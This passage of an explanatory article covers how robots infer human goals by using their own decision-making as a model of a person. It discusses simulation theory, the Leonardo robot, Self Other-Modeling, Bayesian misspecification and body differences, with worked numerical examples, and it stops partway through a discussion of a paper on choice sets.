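# When a robot's self-model is a poor proxy for a human mind

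## How a robot uses itself as a model of a person

Robots that work around people have to work out what those people are trying to do, mostly by watching them, because people rarely announce their goals. Roboticists call this goal inference. In one method, self-as-simulator reasoning, the robot runs its own decision-making process on the person's situation and looks for the goal that would have led it to act as the person just did.

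A woman walks into a kitchen where there is a household robot and reaches for the combination lock on a box. The robot has its own routine for getting food out of locked boxes, which is to undo the lock, lift the lid and take the food. Reaching for a lock is how that routine begins, and the robot has a record of someone putting cookies in this box, so it infers that she wants the cookies and fetches her a packet from the cupboard. The method is attractive because the robot reuses what it already has for its own use, and nobody has to write down facts about what people want. Its weakness is that the robot reaches a conclusion about the woman by reasoning only about itself.

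### Simulation theory

The idea comes from a dispute about how people understand each other. Theory-theory holds that people reason from a largely unspoken body of knowledge about how minds work, much as they reason about falling objects. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed an alternative, simulation theory, which Alvin Goldman and Paul Harris took up three years later. It holds that people use their own minds as a model of other people's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* article describes two steps. The simulator first generates pretend beliefs and desires meant to match the other person's. She then runs her own decision-making on them, without acting on the result, and attributes that result to the other person. Defenders like the theory's simplicity, since someone who can use her own mind this way does not also need a stock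 of psychological laws.

Simulation theorists accept that a simulation can fail in two ways. The simulator's decision-making may differ from the other person's, or the pretend beliefs and desires may not match the real ones. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected that people also make systematic errors in predicting each other where neither explanation looks likely, and that a faulty folk theory of psychology would easily explain these errors. Many researchers now hold hybrid views, and Goldman himself came to accept that theory can help select the pretend inputs. Someone building a robot does not need to settle this debate, because a robot that simulates a person can fail in the same two ways whichever account of human psychology is correct.

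### Leonardo

*Theory of mind* is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and desires. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) credits Brian Scassellati's 2002 paper on a humanoid robot as the first systematic attempt to bring developmental models of that capacity into robotics. Gray introduced simulation theory soon afterwards in an MIT master's thesis, *Goal and action inference for helpful robots using self as simulator* (2004). Gray argued that being able to perform an action helps one recognise it in others, so a robot could reuse its own representation of actions and goals to infer the goals of the people around it.

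Leonardo, a humanoid robot with 65 degrees of freedom at the MIT Media Lab, made the approach known. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) gives the fullest description. Leonardo's perception system extracts features from sensor data, its belief system assembles them into a running record of objects, its intention system picks what to do, and its motor system moves the body. These systems produce Leonardo's own behaviour in generation mode. In simulation mode, they run on a person's situation to estimate that person's mental states.

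The intention system stores what the robot can do as *schemas*. A schema links an action to its preconditions and to its goal, the outcome it should bring about. Schemas form chains because the goal of one can be a precondition of the next. In generation mode, Leonardo starts with the final goal and works back through the chain. Suppose the goal is to obtain cookies. Grasping them requires a clear path, but they are in box A, so Leonardo activates the schema for opening a box, with box A as its target. Box A is locked, so Leonardo then activates the schema for unlocking, with lock A as its target. Between each pair of schemas, a small piece of code called the parameter mapping module derives the second target from the first, in this case lock A from box A.

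In simulation mode Leonardo works up the same chain, starting from a movement it has observed:

1. The perception system recomputes the scene from where the person stands and filters out what they cannot see. The belief system builds a second set of beliefs from the result, in the same format as the robot's own.
2. The motor system maps the person's joints onto Leonardo's skeleton and finds the movement in Leonardo's repertoire that fits best. Here it is a reach.
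3. The intention system collects the schemas that would produce a reach. For each one it searches the model of the person's beliefs for an object of the right type close to the person's hand. There is a lock there, so unlocking stays in. There is no button, so pressing a button drops out.
4. Unlocking is a precondition of opening, so Leonardo moves up a level and runs the mapping module in reverse, from lock to box. The rule is simple geometry: a lock belongs to a box if it lies within 20 centimetres of the box's hasp. The next step up goes from the box to whatever the person believes is inside.
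5. The climb ends when there is no longer exactly one valid next step. Leonardo may have reached the top of the hierarchy, the mapping may fail, or several continuations may fit equally well.

Leonardo attributes to the person the goal at which the climb ends. If the box held both cookies and chips, the climb would stop at the open box, because the robot could not tell which item the person wanted. This caution is sensible but crude, because Leonardo keeps a single goal and no probabilities. Breazeal and colleagues list multiple probabilistic hypotheses among the things a later version would need.

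*Toward Helpful Robot Teammates* (Gray and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier account of the same robot, states the central assumption more directly. Once Leonardo has matched the person's action to one of its own, it takes the person's goal to be the goal it would have if it were performing that action. If the person then fails, Leonardo either performs the action for them or looks for an unmet precondition that might explain the failure and tries to satisfy it. Gray and Breazeal wanted a designer who wrote an action for the robot to get the detector for that action without extra work. They had to make an exception for identifying the object being acted on. When Leonardo acts, a higher-level process selects the object. Leonardo can't observe that choice when a person acts, so each action needs an extra routine that guesses the target, usually by picking the suitable object nearest the person's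 hand.

In Breazeal and colleagues' simplest test, a person tried to open a sealed box that they knew contained a bag of chips. Leonardo lacks the dexterity to hand things over, so it used a remote control that could open either of two small boxes near the person. It opened the one with matching chips. When 20 human volunteers faced the same task with a stock of food beside them, 16 handed over the right item and two the wrong one. Leonardo also succeeded on harder versions in which the person had a false belief about where the food was.

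I would not infer much about the robot's success rate from this. Breazeal and colleagues do not report one, and they list only a single behaviour for the robot per task and condition. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on people and objects to the millimetre, and there were only two kinds of food. More importantly, the robot's schemas covered what the people in the experiment were doing. Breazeal and colleagues cite Martha Pollack's 1990 complaint that plan-recognition programs wrongly assume that the observer and the actor know the same recipes. Leonardo can represent a person's mistaken beliefs about the world, which addresses another of Pollack's complaints, but it still interprets every action using its own recipes.

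### The same idea in a neural network

Leonardo's designers wrote its schemas by hand. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that learns. The method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), uses optimisation to answer the question "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?"

An SOM agent has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation for a given goal. The policy is a neural network with three inputs: the state of the game from the agent's own position, the agent's own goal, and its current estimate of the other player's goal. To predict the other player's move, the agent runs the same network with the same weights, but it enters the state of the game from the other player's position and swaps the two goals.

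After the other player moves, the agent computes an error from how improbable the network had rated that move. SOM reduces this error by adjusting its estimate of the other player's goal, rather than the network's weights as ordinary training would. It typically makes ten adjustments per move, starting from equal probabilities for all the goals. The most probable goal then goes into the copy of the network that picks the agent's own next move. The weights change only at the end of each game, through standard reinforcement learning on the agent's own reward.

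Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three baselines: an agent with no model of the other player, an agent whose network had an extra output that predicted the other player's next move, and an agent with a separate network for that prediction. They also trained an agent that received the other player's true goal, as an upper bound on performance.

In the coin game, two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid with four coins in each of three colours, and each agent has a secret goal colour. Their shared reward is the square of the number of coins they collect in one agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third. An agent therefore gains by working out its partner's colour. SOM beat all the baselines and picked up clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the third colour. The baselines picked up these two colours in equal numbers,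 so they had not worked out the partner's goal, even though two of them could predict the partner's next move about half the time.

In the competitive recipe game, each agent needs certain items to complete a recipe, and there are only enough for one to finish. SOM won roughly 75 to 80 per cent of its games against the baselines and lost heavily to the agent that knew its opponent's goal.

The door game is the most instructive for thinking about people. Two agents share a room with five doors on one side and five switches on the other, and a door stays open only while someone stands on its switch. One agent has to give up its own goal, infer which door its partner is heading for, and stand on the right switch. The two agents therefore do different jobs, and an agent can use its own policy to infer its partner's goal only if it has learned both jobs. An agent that had only held switches would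 have no policy for walking to a door. The SOM agents did learn both jobs. They outperformed the baselines on average, but by less than in the other games, and they took longer to identify the partner's goal.

Across the three games, the agents settled on the correct goal and kept to it until the end in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. This is good evidence that the method works among agents that resemble each other. The players had the same moves and a full view of the same grid, and no humans took part. Raileanu and colleagues leave departures from the assumption that "the other player is just like the self", such as different action spaces, to future work.

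### The formula

Leonardo and SOM can both be seen as rough versions of one calculation:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × π_robot(action | the person's situation, goal)

The term on the left is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given the action the robot has just observed. P(goal) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to that goal before it observed the action. π_robot is the robot's own policy. It supplies the *likelihood*, which is the probability a model gives to the observed action if the person had that goal. "The person's situation" is the robot's estimate of where they are, what is around them and what they know about it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

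Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants either the cookies or a clear counter, and the robot initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. If the robot wanted the cookies, it would reach for the lock with probability 0.8. If it wanted to clear the counter, it would usually take the box by the sides and would reach for the lock with probability 0.1. Multiplying each of these by 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.05, so when the woman reaches for the lock, the probability that she wants the cookies is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. If the robot had started at 0.2 for cookies, perhaps because she has just had dinner, the same reach would raise the probability to 0.67.

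This is Bayes' rule with one term replaced. The rule requires the probability that *this woman* would reach for the lock, which is given by her policy, π_person. The robot does not have π_person, so it uses π_robot. This substitution can fail in the two ways that simulation theorists describe. The robot may have the wrong policy, or it may give that policy the wrong situation as input.

Leonardo's version has all-or-nothing likelihoods, since a schema either fits the action or does not. The robot commits itself only while exactly one candidate is left. SOM has graded likelihoods but passes only the best-scoring goal to the acting network.

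Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fills the same slot differently. It infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the person, from the person's behaviour and an assumed link between reward and behaviour. A goal is a simple case, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. In the same notation:

P(reward | action) ∝ P(reward) × π_assumed(action | the person's situation, reward)

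Here π_assumed is a general rule about how people choose, and it need not have anything to do with how the robot is controlled. Raileanu and colleagues describe IRL as assuming that behaviour is nearly optimal. Strict optimality would be a brittle assumption, because one clumsy movement would rule out the person's true goal. Albrecht and Stone (2018) similarly note in their survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that models in which an agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances leave no room for mistakes, which people make often.

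A standard way to leave room for them is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

π(action | situation, reward) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(option))

Q is the value of an option, roughly the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The sum runs over the choice set, which is all the actions the person can produce. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best.

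The higher β is, the more the robot infers from the same action. Suppose the woman can only reach for the lock or take the box by the sides. Reaching for the lock has value 1 if she wants the cookies and 0 if she wants a clear counter, and taking the box by the sides has the opposite values. If the robot starts by treating the two goals as equally likely and then sees her reach for the lock, the probability it assigns to her wanting the cookies is 0.50 when β is 0, 0.73 when β is 1, and 0.95 when β is 3.

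The two approaches can coincide. If a robot picks its own actions by the Boltzmann formula and uses that policy to interpret people, it is doing IRL with its own values, choice set and β.

### Who still does this

Recent research mostly keeps the formula but replaces π_robot. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes the usual approach to modelling other agents as training a dedicated neural module, and contrasts this with SOM, which reuses the agent's own policy.

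Two robotics papers from the summer of 2026 show alternatives to using the robot's self-model as a model of a person. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives the robot a "policy bank" for each candidate goal, a collection of realistic ways in which a human might pursue it. The method therefore allows for people who pursue the same goal differently, though it assumes that a person sticks to one policy throughout an interaction. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a large language model. A person and a robot work on a construction that they see from different sides, and the robot does not know the person's target. For each possible target, the language model generates plausible human actions. A second step compares these with what the person has done, and the robot's planner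 uses the resulting probabilities. The robot's own policy plays no part in the predictions. Experiments would have to show whether a language model is a better proxy for a person than the robot's own controller, and the answer may well vary from task to task.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, treats a person's goals and beliefs as hidden variables that the robot must keep estimating from the person's actions. It calls for estimates that are accurate and well calibrated, but takes no position on where the likelihoods should come from.

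Some work still follows the older idea. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) presents a framework, inspired by simulation theory, that detects other agents and reconstructs their policies. An undated project at Boğaziçi University, *Imagining Other's Goals in Cognitive Robots*, aims to infer people's goals from unfinished actions. It uses the robot's own sensorimotor control and its own mechanisms for detecting what actions objects allow, which is close to what Leonardo did.

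Robots that run on vision-language models, which process images and text together, could in principle infer a person's goal with or without using themselves as a model. Such a model might answer a question about what the person wants from an image of the scene, without involving the robot's policy. But a controller that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movement is also a policy, with the goal supplied in words. A designer could give it the woman's situation, try "get the cookies" and "clear the counter" in turn, and compare how probable each instruction makes her reach. That would be self-as-simulator reasoning in the full sense, but the designer would first have to translate her arm movement into commands for the robot's arm.

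## Working out which differences change the inferred goal

Many differences between a robot and the people around it are harmless. A robot with a three-fingered gripper picks up a box differently from a woman with a five-fingered hand, but it may still correctly infer why she picked hers up. A designer needs a way to tell these differences from those that make the robot infer the wrong goal.

### The likelihood ratio

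Take two candidate goals, A and B, and an observed action, a. Writing Bayes' rule once for each goal and dividing the first by the second gives:

P(A | a) / P(B | a) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [π_robot(a | A) / π_robot(a | B)]

The policy still depends on the person's situation, which the formula omits for readability. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable A is than B after the robot has seen the action. The first bracket is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the action is under A than under B, according to the robot's self-model.

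Using π_robot instead of π_person doesn't affect the prior odds, so it changes the inferred goal only if it changes the likelihood ratio. Both likelihoods can be badly wrong and still give the right result if their ratio is correct.

Suppose a row of open boxes stands on the kitchen counter, and the woman is either looking for cookies or tidying up. At each box, she either pulls it towards her or leaves it where it is. She pulls a box with probability 0.60 when looking for cookies and 0.30 when tidying. The robot would do so with probabilities of only 0.10 and 0.05, so it predicts her behaviour very badly, expecting one pull for every six she makes. But both are twice as likely to pull a box when looking for cookies as when tidying. If the robot starts with equal priors and sees her pull a box, it therefore assigns a probability of 0.67 to her looking for cookies, as it would using her actual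 probabilities.

A tall robot in the same kitchen does much worse. It can see into most of the boxes without touching them, so it would pull a box with probability 0.2 when looking for cookies. When tidying, it would pull one with probability 0.6, because it can lift a box only when the box is close to its body. The robot therefore treats a pull as evidence for tidying, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3. Starting from equal priors, it lowers its probability that she wants cookies to 0.25 after one pull, when it should raise it to 0.67. After three pulls, its estimate is 0.04 instead of the correct 0.89.

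### Why watching for longer can make it worse

One might hope that the tall robot would correct itself as the woman worked her way along the counter. To see whether it does, take the logarithm of the odds, so that each new observation adds to the total instead of multiplying it. Positive log odds favour cookies and negative ones favour tidying. Each box she pulls adds ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. Each box she leaves alone adds ln(0.8/0.4), or +0.69. If she really is looking for cookies, she pulls 60 per cent of the boxes, and the average change per box is:

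0.6 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ −0.38

So the robot drifts towards the wrong goal, though this might not show at first if she happens to leave the first few boxes alone. The probability that the robot favours the wrong goal is 0.60 after one box and about 0.95 after ten. In a typical run of ten boxes, with six pulls, the robot gives the cookies a final probability of 0.02, whereas a robot with an accurate model of her would give them 0.87.

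The same robot is also wrong when she is tidying. She pulls only 30 per cent of the boxes, and the robot's log odds for cookies rise by about 0.16 per box. With enough observations, it will infer the wrong goal in both cases.

A good prior only delays this. If the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that she wants cookies, its log odds are about 2.2. Each box lowers them by 0.38, so about six boxes bring the robot to even odds. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior loses influence as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot fix misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and how the data arise.

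The calculation treats each box as an independent choice. A robot that samples its camera ten times a second could easily break this assumption by counting three frames of one slow pull as three pulls. It would then reach 0.04 when the evidence supports 0.25.

### Checking the actions the person did not take

The first robot, with its likelihoods of 0.10 and 0.05, gave the right answer when the woman pulled a box. Whether it also does so when she leaves one alone depends on what the robot itself would do when it doesn't pull a box. A weak version of the robot cannot move most boxes, so it leaves them alone. A cautious version stops at five out of six boxes to ask for permission, whatever its goal, and chooses as she does at the rest.

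| | Looking for cookies | Tidying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman pulls the box | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Woman leaves it | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Weak robot pulls the box | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Weak robot leaves it | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cautious robot pulls the box | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Cautious robot leaves it | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The cautious robot has the right ratio for both of the woman's actions, so it always reaches the same conclusion as a robot with a perfect model of her. The weak robot treats a box left alone as almost no evidence, when it is fairly good evidence that she is tidying. If she is tidying and pulls three boxes out of ten, the weak robot puts the probability that her goal is the cookies at 0.85, when the correct figure is 0.14.

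A designer therefore has to compare the ratios for every action the person might take under these goals. One correct ratio is enough for a single observation of that action, but a robot that watches for longer will see the other actions too.

### Where the robot's belief settles

The weak robot and the tall robot illustrate a general result about Bayesian learners whose models are wrong. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, such a learner's posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes these hypotheses as the best available approximations to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart,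 2006) proved a much more general version of Berk's result.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts what a person does. To calculate it, we divide the actual frequency of each action by the frequency the hypothesis predicts, then take the logarithm. We then average the results, weighting each action by its actual frequency. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every frequency right and infinite if it rules out an action the person sometimes takes.

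The drift in the last example is the difference between two of these divergences. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the underlying identity: the difference in divergence between two hypotheses equals the difference in their average log-loss. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis assigned to what happened. When the woman is tidying, the tall robot's cookie hypothesis has a divergence of 0.03 from her behaviour and its tidying hypothesis has one of 0.18. The cookie hypothesis is closer, so the robot settles on it, with a drift of about 0.16 per box.

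In the other case, she is looking for cookies. The tall robot's cookie hypothesis has a divergence of 0.38, but its tidying hypothesis has a divergence of zero, because she pulls 60 per cent of the boxes when searching and the robot would pull 60 per cent when tidying. The robot ends up inferring the wrong goal while predicting her behaviour perfectly, so a detection method that checks only how well it predicts her would miss the error.

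Overall distance from the person is also a poor measure of a self-model. The cautious robot's cookie hypothesis has a divergence of 1.79 from the behaviour of a woman looking for cookies, nearly five times that of the tall robot. It still finds the right goal because its tidying hypothesis is even further away, at 1.98. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures model error by the divergence between the real and assumed policies and, under certain assumptions, derives an upper limit on the resulting error in an inferred reward. A small divergence can therefore be reassuring, although a large one does not show that the robot has inferred the wrong goal.

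The convergence result has limits. Berk pointed out that the final set can contain more than one hypothesis and that the posterior need not settle within it. If two goals are equally close to the person's behaviour, the drift between them is zero and the robot's belief can keep swinging from one to the other. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, constructed examples in which the usual condition on the prior does not guarantee convergence. Grünwald and van Ommen found a failure in simulations of ordinary linear regression. The fitted models had equal noise at every data point, but about half the points actually had none, and the posterior moved to ever more complicated models, far from the one closest to the truth.

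These complications don't help the tall robot, because with a short list of goals and independent observations, the law of large numbers is enough to move its belief to the nearest hypothesis. They matter more for a robot that infers a reward function with many parameters. Most of these theorems also assume independent observations, but a person's successive moves are rarely independent. Shalizi covers dependent data, under further conditions, and finds that belief in a hypothesis falls exponentially, at a rate set by how much faster its divergence grows than that of the best available hypothesis.

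Statisticians often respond to misspecification by raising the likelihood to a power below one, which makes each observation count for less. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this worked well in their regressions, where the nearest model was good but the posterior failed to reach it. The tall robot's posterior does reach the nearest hypothesis, but that hypothesis is the wrong goal. A power of 0.5 would halve the drift to −0.19 per box without changing its direction.

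### How much mismatch matters in practice

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe a program that models a person as a planner who looks a limited distance ahead, acts on the resulting partial plan, and then plans again. This is a designed model of people rather than a robot's self-model, but when its assumptions are wrong, the same question arises of which differences change the inferred goal. They tested the program on simulated agents whose settings differed from those it assumed.

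In one task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and a program infers which word it is. When the program's assumptions about the agent were correct, it ranked the right word first in 87 per cent of cases by the time the agent was three-quarters of the way through. Accuracy fell only to 83 per cent when agents searched more randomly than the program assumed, and to 82 per cent when they followed the Boltzmann formula. It fell much further, to 43 per cent, when agents used a cruder rule of thumb than the program assumed to estimate how far they were from finishing.

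Mismatch did not always reduce accuracy. In a maze task with three possible goals, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent when agents used a better rule of thumb than the program assumed. The program also did reasonably well on five human volunteers, with 73 per cent accuracy on the blocks and 79 per cent in the maze.

These figures fit the idea that many differences do not change the ranking of goals, but they do not isolate the effect of a wrong model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the decline to behaviour so random that it is hard to infer any goal from it. A fairer test would take the agents with the crude rule of thumb and compare the program's accuracy with that of a version given their rule. The difference would be the accuracy lost to the mismatch.

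### Four differences to check

A designer cannot compare ratios for every difference between a robot and a person, so it helps to know which part of the self-model each one affects. Differences in body and skill affect the policy, while differences in senses and knowledge affect the situation that the robot should feed into it, because they determine what the person thinks is in front of them.

Researchers have encountered all four differences. Raileanu and colleagues set aside different action spaces, which are a difference of body. For the other three, Hong and colleagues cite earlier work on people's false beliefs and imperfect perception, and describe people who operate a robot arm badly because its controls are unfamiliar. Their poor control can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

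Tastes are not on the list. If the woman likes cookies more than the robot's designer expected, the robot starts with the wrong prior, but observation can correct it as long as the ratios are right and the prior for cookies is not zero.

For each pair of goals that the robot might confuse, the designer can ask:

- Body: is there an action that the robot would favour for one goal and avoid for the other only because of its own reach, strength or shape?
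- Senses: can the robot perceive something that the person cannot, or the reverse, that would change which action suits which goal?
- Knowledge: if the person believed something different about the scene, would the same action point to the other goal?
- Skill: when the person pursues one goal, do their usual mistakes and shortcuts look like what the robot would do on purpose for the other?

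## Allowing for a different body

A robot has to recognise that a woman has reached for a lock before it can work out why it would have done the same. Her arm differs from the robot's in its joints, proportions and limits, so none of her movements exactly matches one of the robot's. Even when the robot finds its nearest equivalent, her movement may have taken more effort than the robot's would, and she may have had fewer alternatives.

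### Which movement counts as the same

Roboticists call the problem of matching behaviour between different bodies the correspondence problem. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe an imitator that watches someone pass through a series of subgoals and has to find actions of its own that lead through corresponding subgoals. The right match can be ambiguous even between similar bodies, where pairing left arm with left arm looks obvious. A woman copying someone who faces her could reasonably raise either arm, depending on whether she wants the same arm or the mirror image. If two arms have different numbers of joints, there is no simple one-to-one match between their movements. Dolphins that imitate human trainers use their tails to copy what the trainers do with their legs.

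Formally, a correspondence pairs the states and action sequences of one body with those of the other. If both agents start in paired states and carry out paired action sequences, they must end up in paired states. Suppose the correspondence pairs the woman's resting arm with the robot's folded arm, and her reach with the robot's extension. Then it must also pair her hand on the lock with the robot's gripper on the lock.

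Many correspondences meet this condition, so the designer also needs an error measure, which adds up the mismatch at each step. The choice of measure determines what counts as the same behaviour. If the robot compares only actions, such as joint angles, it looks for someone moving as it would move, and may not recognise that a woman with full hands is opening a box with her elbow. Comparing only the final state allows for any way of opening the box, but the robot then can't recognise her goal until the box is open, which is late if it is supposed to help.

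Researchers are still working on this problem. *DIRIGENt* (2025), which presents a method for robots to imitate people, describes earlier work that minimises the difference between the person's joints and the robot's, and other work that avoids comparing joints by making a human demonstration look like a robot's. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) points out that IRL resolves the problem implicitly, though it takes a lot of computation. A robot that has learned what someone wants can find its own way of achieving it. But to infer what the person wants, the robot still needs to know what else the person could have done.

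### How Leonardo learned the match

In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn criticise the usual practice of building a fixed mapping into the robot. The robot Leonardo instead learned its mapping from a person who imitated it.

In *Learning From and About Others* (2004), Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues began with the face. A camera system located 22 points on the person's eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. A simulated version of Leonardo moved its own face through various expressions. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, the robot detected when someone was imitating it and trained a neural network on those moments. Because Leonardo always has a record of its own pose, each imitation gives it a matched pair, consisting of the person's face as the camera sees it and the joint positions that produced the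 same expression on its own face. After enough pairs, the network can convert a new human expression into Leonardo's joint positions. The team later used the same procedure for the arms and torso, first with a motion-capture suit and then with optical tracking.

Breazeal and colleagues (2009) give two preconditions. The person must have a consistent sense of how to mimic the robot's poses and be willing to go through the exercise.

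When a person copies the robot, consistency matters more than accuracy. Suppose a woman with a stiff shoulder plays the game, and each time Leonardo raises its arm fully, she raises hers about halfway, as far as she can. The network learns that her half-raised arm corresponds to the robot's full reach, which is probably what she means by it. But if her shoulder loosens during the day, or she sometimes copies with the mirror-image arm, the same robot pose will go with several human ones and the mapping will be unreliable. A mapping learned from her could also make the robot mistake a half-raised arm for a full reach when it watches her husband, whose shoulder isn't stiff.

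Leonardo stores the movements it uses for matching as a network of poses, with links showing which pose can follow which. It might have six basic reaches and blend them to cover its whole workspace. To identify a movement it has seen, it keeps a running record of the best-matching poses, each of which counts toward the movement it belongs to. Breazeal and colleagues call this a simple heuristic that was good enough for their experiment, and they explored a more general method for distinguishing among more movements.

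The vote always selects a stored movement, even when none fits well. If a woman nudges a box aside with her hip, Leonardo will match her movement to the closest one it has stored and then infer a goal from that match, unless the designer also requires a minimum quality of fit.

### When the person has to move like the robot

In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) tested how closely a person has to match the robot. They trained one neural network both to plan the actions of Torobo, a humanoid robot, and to infer goals from what it observed. Torobo learned to pick up a red cylinder with both arms and either place it on a platform or swing it up and down. The training data contained 120 examples of placing and 80 of swinging.

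For the goal-inference test, an experimenter moved the cylinder by hand, imitating the robot. Torobo tracked only the cylinder, using its own head angles as it followed the object, so it didn't have to match a human arm to a robot arm. It inferred the goal correctly in all five swinging trials and three of the five placing trials.

Matsumoto and colleagues explain that the person had to move the cylinder in a way that closely matched the movement Torobo had learned, which people find hard to do consistently. Placing was especially sensitive to timing and position, and the robot tracked the cylinder less precisely at a distance. In a simpler simulation, the same method successfully inferred the goals from test movements generated much like the training data.

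With only five trials, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The test was also easier than home use would be, because the experimenter was trying to move like the robot, and someone putting away a cylinder at home would have no reason to. Still, the study shows that ignoring the person's body does not remove the problem, because the object's path and timing depend on the body that moves it.

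### The same movement at a different cost

Even a perfect match between the robot's movements and a person's would leave out how hard each movement is for the person. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants a drink and can use a mug on a high shelf or a glass on the counter. Under hypothesis M, she values the mug at 4 and the glass at 2. Under hypothesis G, these values are reversed. The robot starts with equal priors and assumes that she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. It can fetch either object without effort, so its self-model assigns both an effort penalty of zero.

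She takes the glass. According to the robot's costs, she would do this with probability e² / (e² + e⁴), or 0.12, if she preferred the mug, and with probability 0.88 if she preferred the glass. The robot therefore gives M a probability of 0.12.

But she has a stiff shoulder, and having to reach the high shelf takes 4 off the mug's value to her. Under M, the mug is worth 4 − 4 = 0 and the glass is worth 2, so she takes the glass with probability 0.88. Under G, the mug is worth 2 − 4 = −2 and the glass is worth 4, so she takes the glass with probability 0.998. These likelihoods give M a probability of 0.47, so her choice is almost no evidence of which one she prefers.

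If she makes the same choice five days in a row, the robot's probability for M falls to about 0.00005, when it should be 0.35. The robot also underestimates the evidence on the rare day when she reaches for the mug, giving M a probability of 0.88. The correct figure is 0.98, because someone who preferred the glass would hardly ever put up with that much discomfort to get a mug.

Only differences in effort between the options matter. If the glass were on the high shelf too, both options would require an effort of 4 from her, the effort would cancel out of the Boltzmann formula, and the robot would reach the right answer even if it ignored her shoulder.

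A designer will rarely know the exact cost, so it is worth checking what happens when the robot's estimate is wrong:

| Assumed cost of reaching the mug | Probability of M if she takes the glass | Probability of M if she takes the mug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the robot's own) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| She cannot reach it | 0.50 | Ruled out |

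In this example it is safer to guess too high than too low. An estimate of 2 already removes more than half of the error, and an estimate of 6 does almost no harm. In the last row, the robot assumes that she can't reach the mug at all, which is the same as removing it from her choice set. She would then take the glass whatever she preferred, so the robot learns nothing from seeing her do it.

### Spilled coffee

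Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study what happens when a robot has the wrong choice set. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and is hard to control, so even the person's best attempt spills some coffee. The robot has to decide whether the person tilted the cup on purpose.

Standard IRL methods assume that the person could have demonstrated any trajectory that the robot's mechanics allow. So even if a robot's model of how people choose is unrelated to its own controller, the set of trajectories it thinks they can choose from may be based on its own body.

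Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. Suppose there are five possible trajectories, which spill 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. If the user wants the cup upright, the value of a trajectory is the fraction of coffee left in the cup. If they want to spill the coffee, the value is the fraction spilled. The robot sees the user spill 75 per cent and infers their goal using β = 5 and equal priors. If it assumes that they could have produced any of the five trajectories, it gives "upright" a probability of 0.08. If it correctly assumes that they could only have spilled 75 or 100 per cent, the probability is 0.78. After three identical demonstrations, these probabilities are 0.0006 and 0.98.

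Jonnavittula and Losey then prove what can happen in the worst case. They assume that the person always picks the best available trajectory, that no two trajectories are equally good, and that the robot's assumed choice set includes the trajectory it observed. For a given reward, the likelihood of a demonstration is then 1 if it is the best in the assumed set and 0 otherwise.

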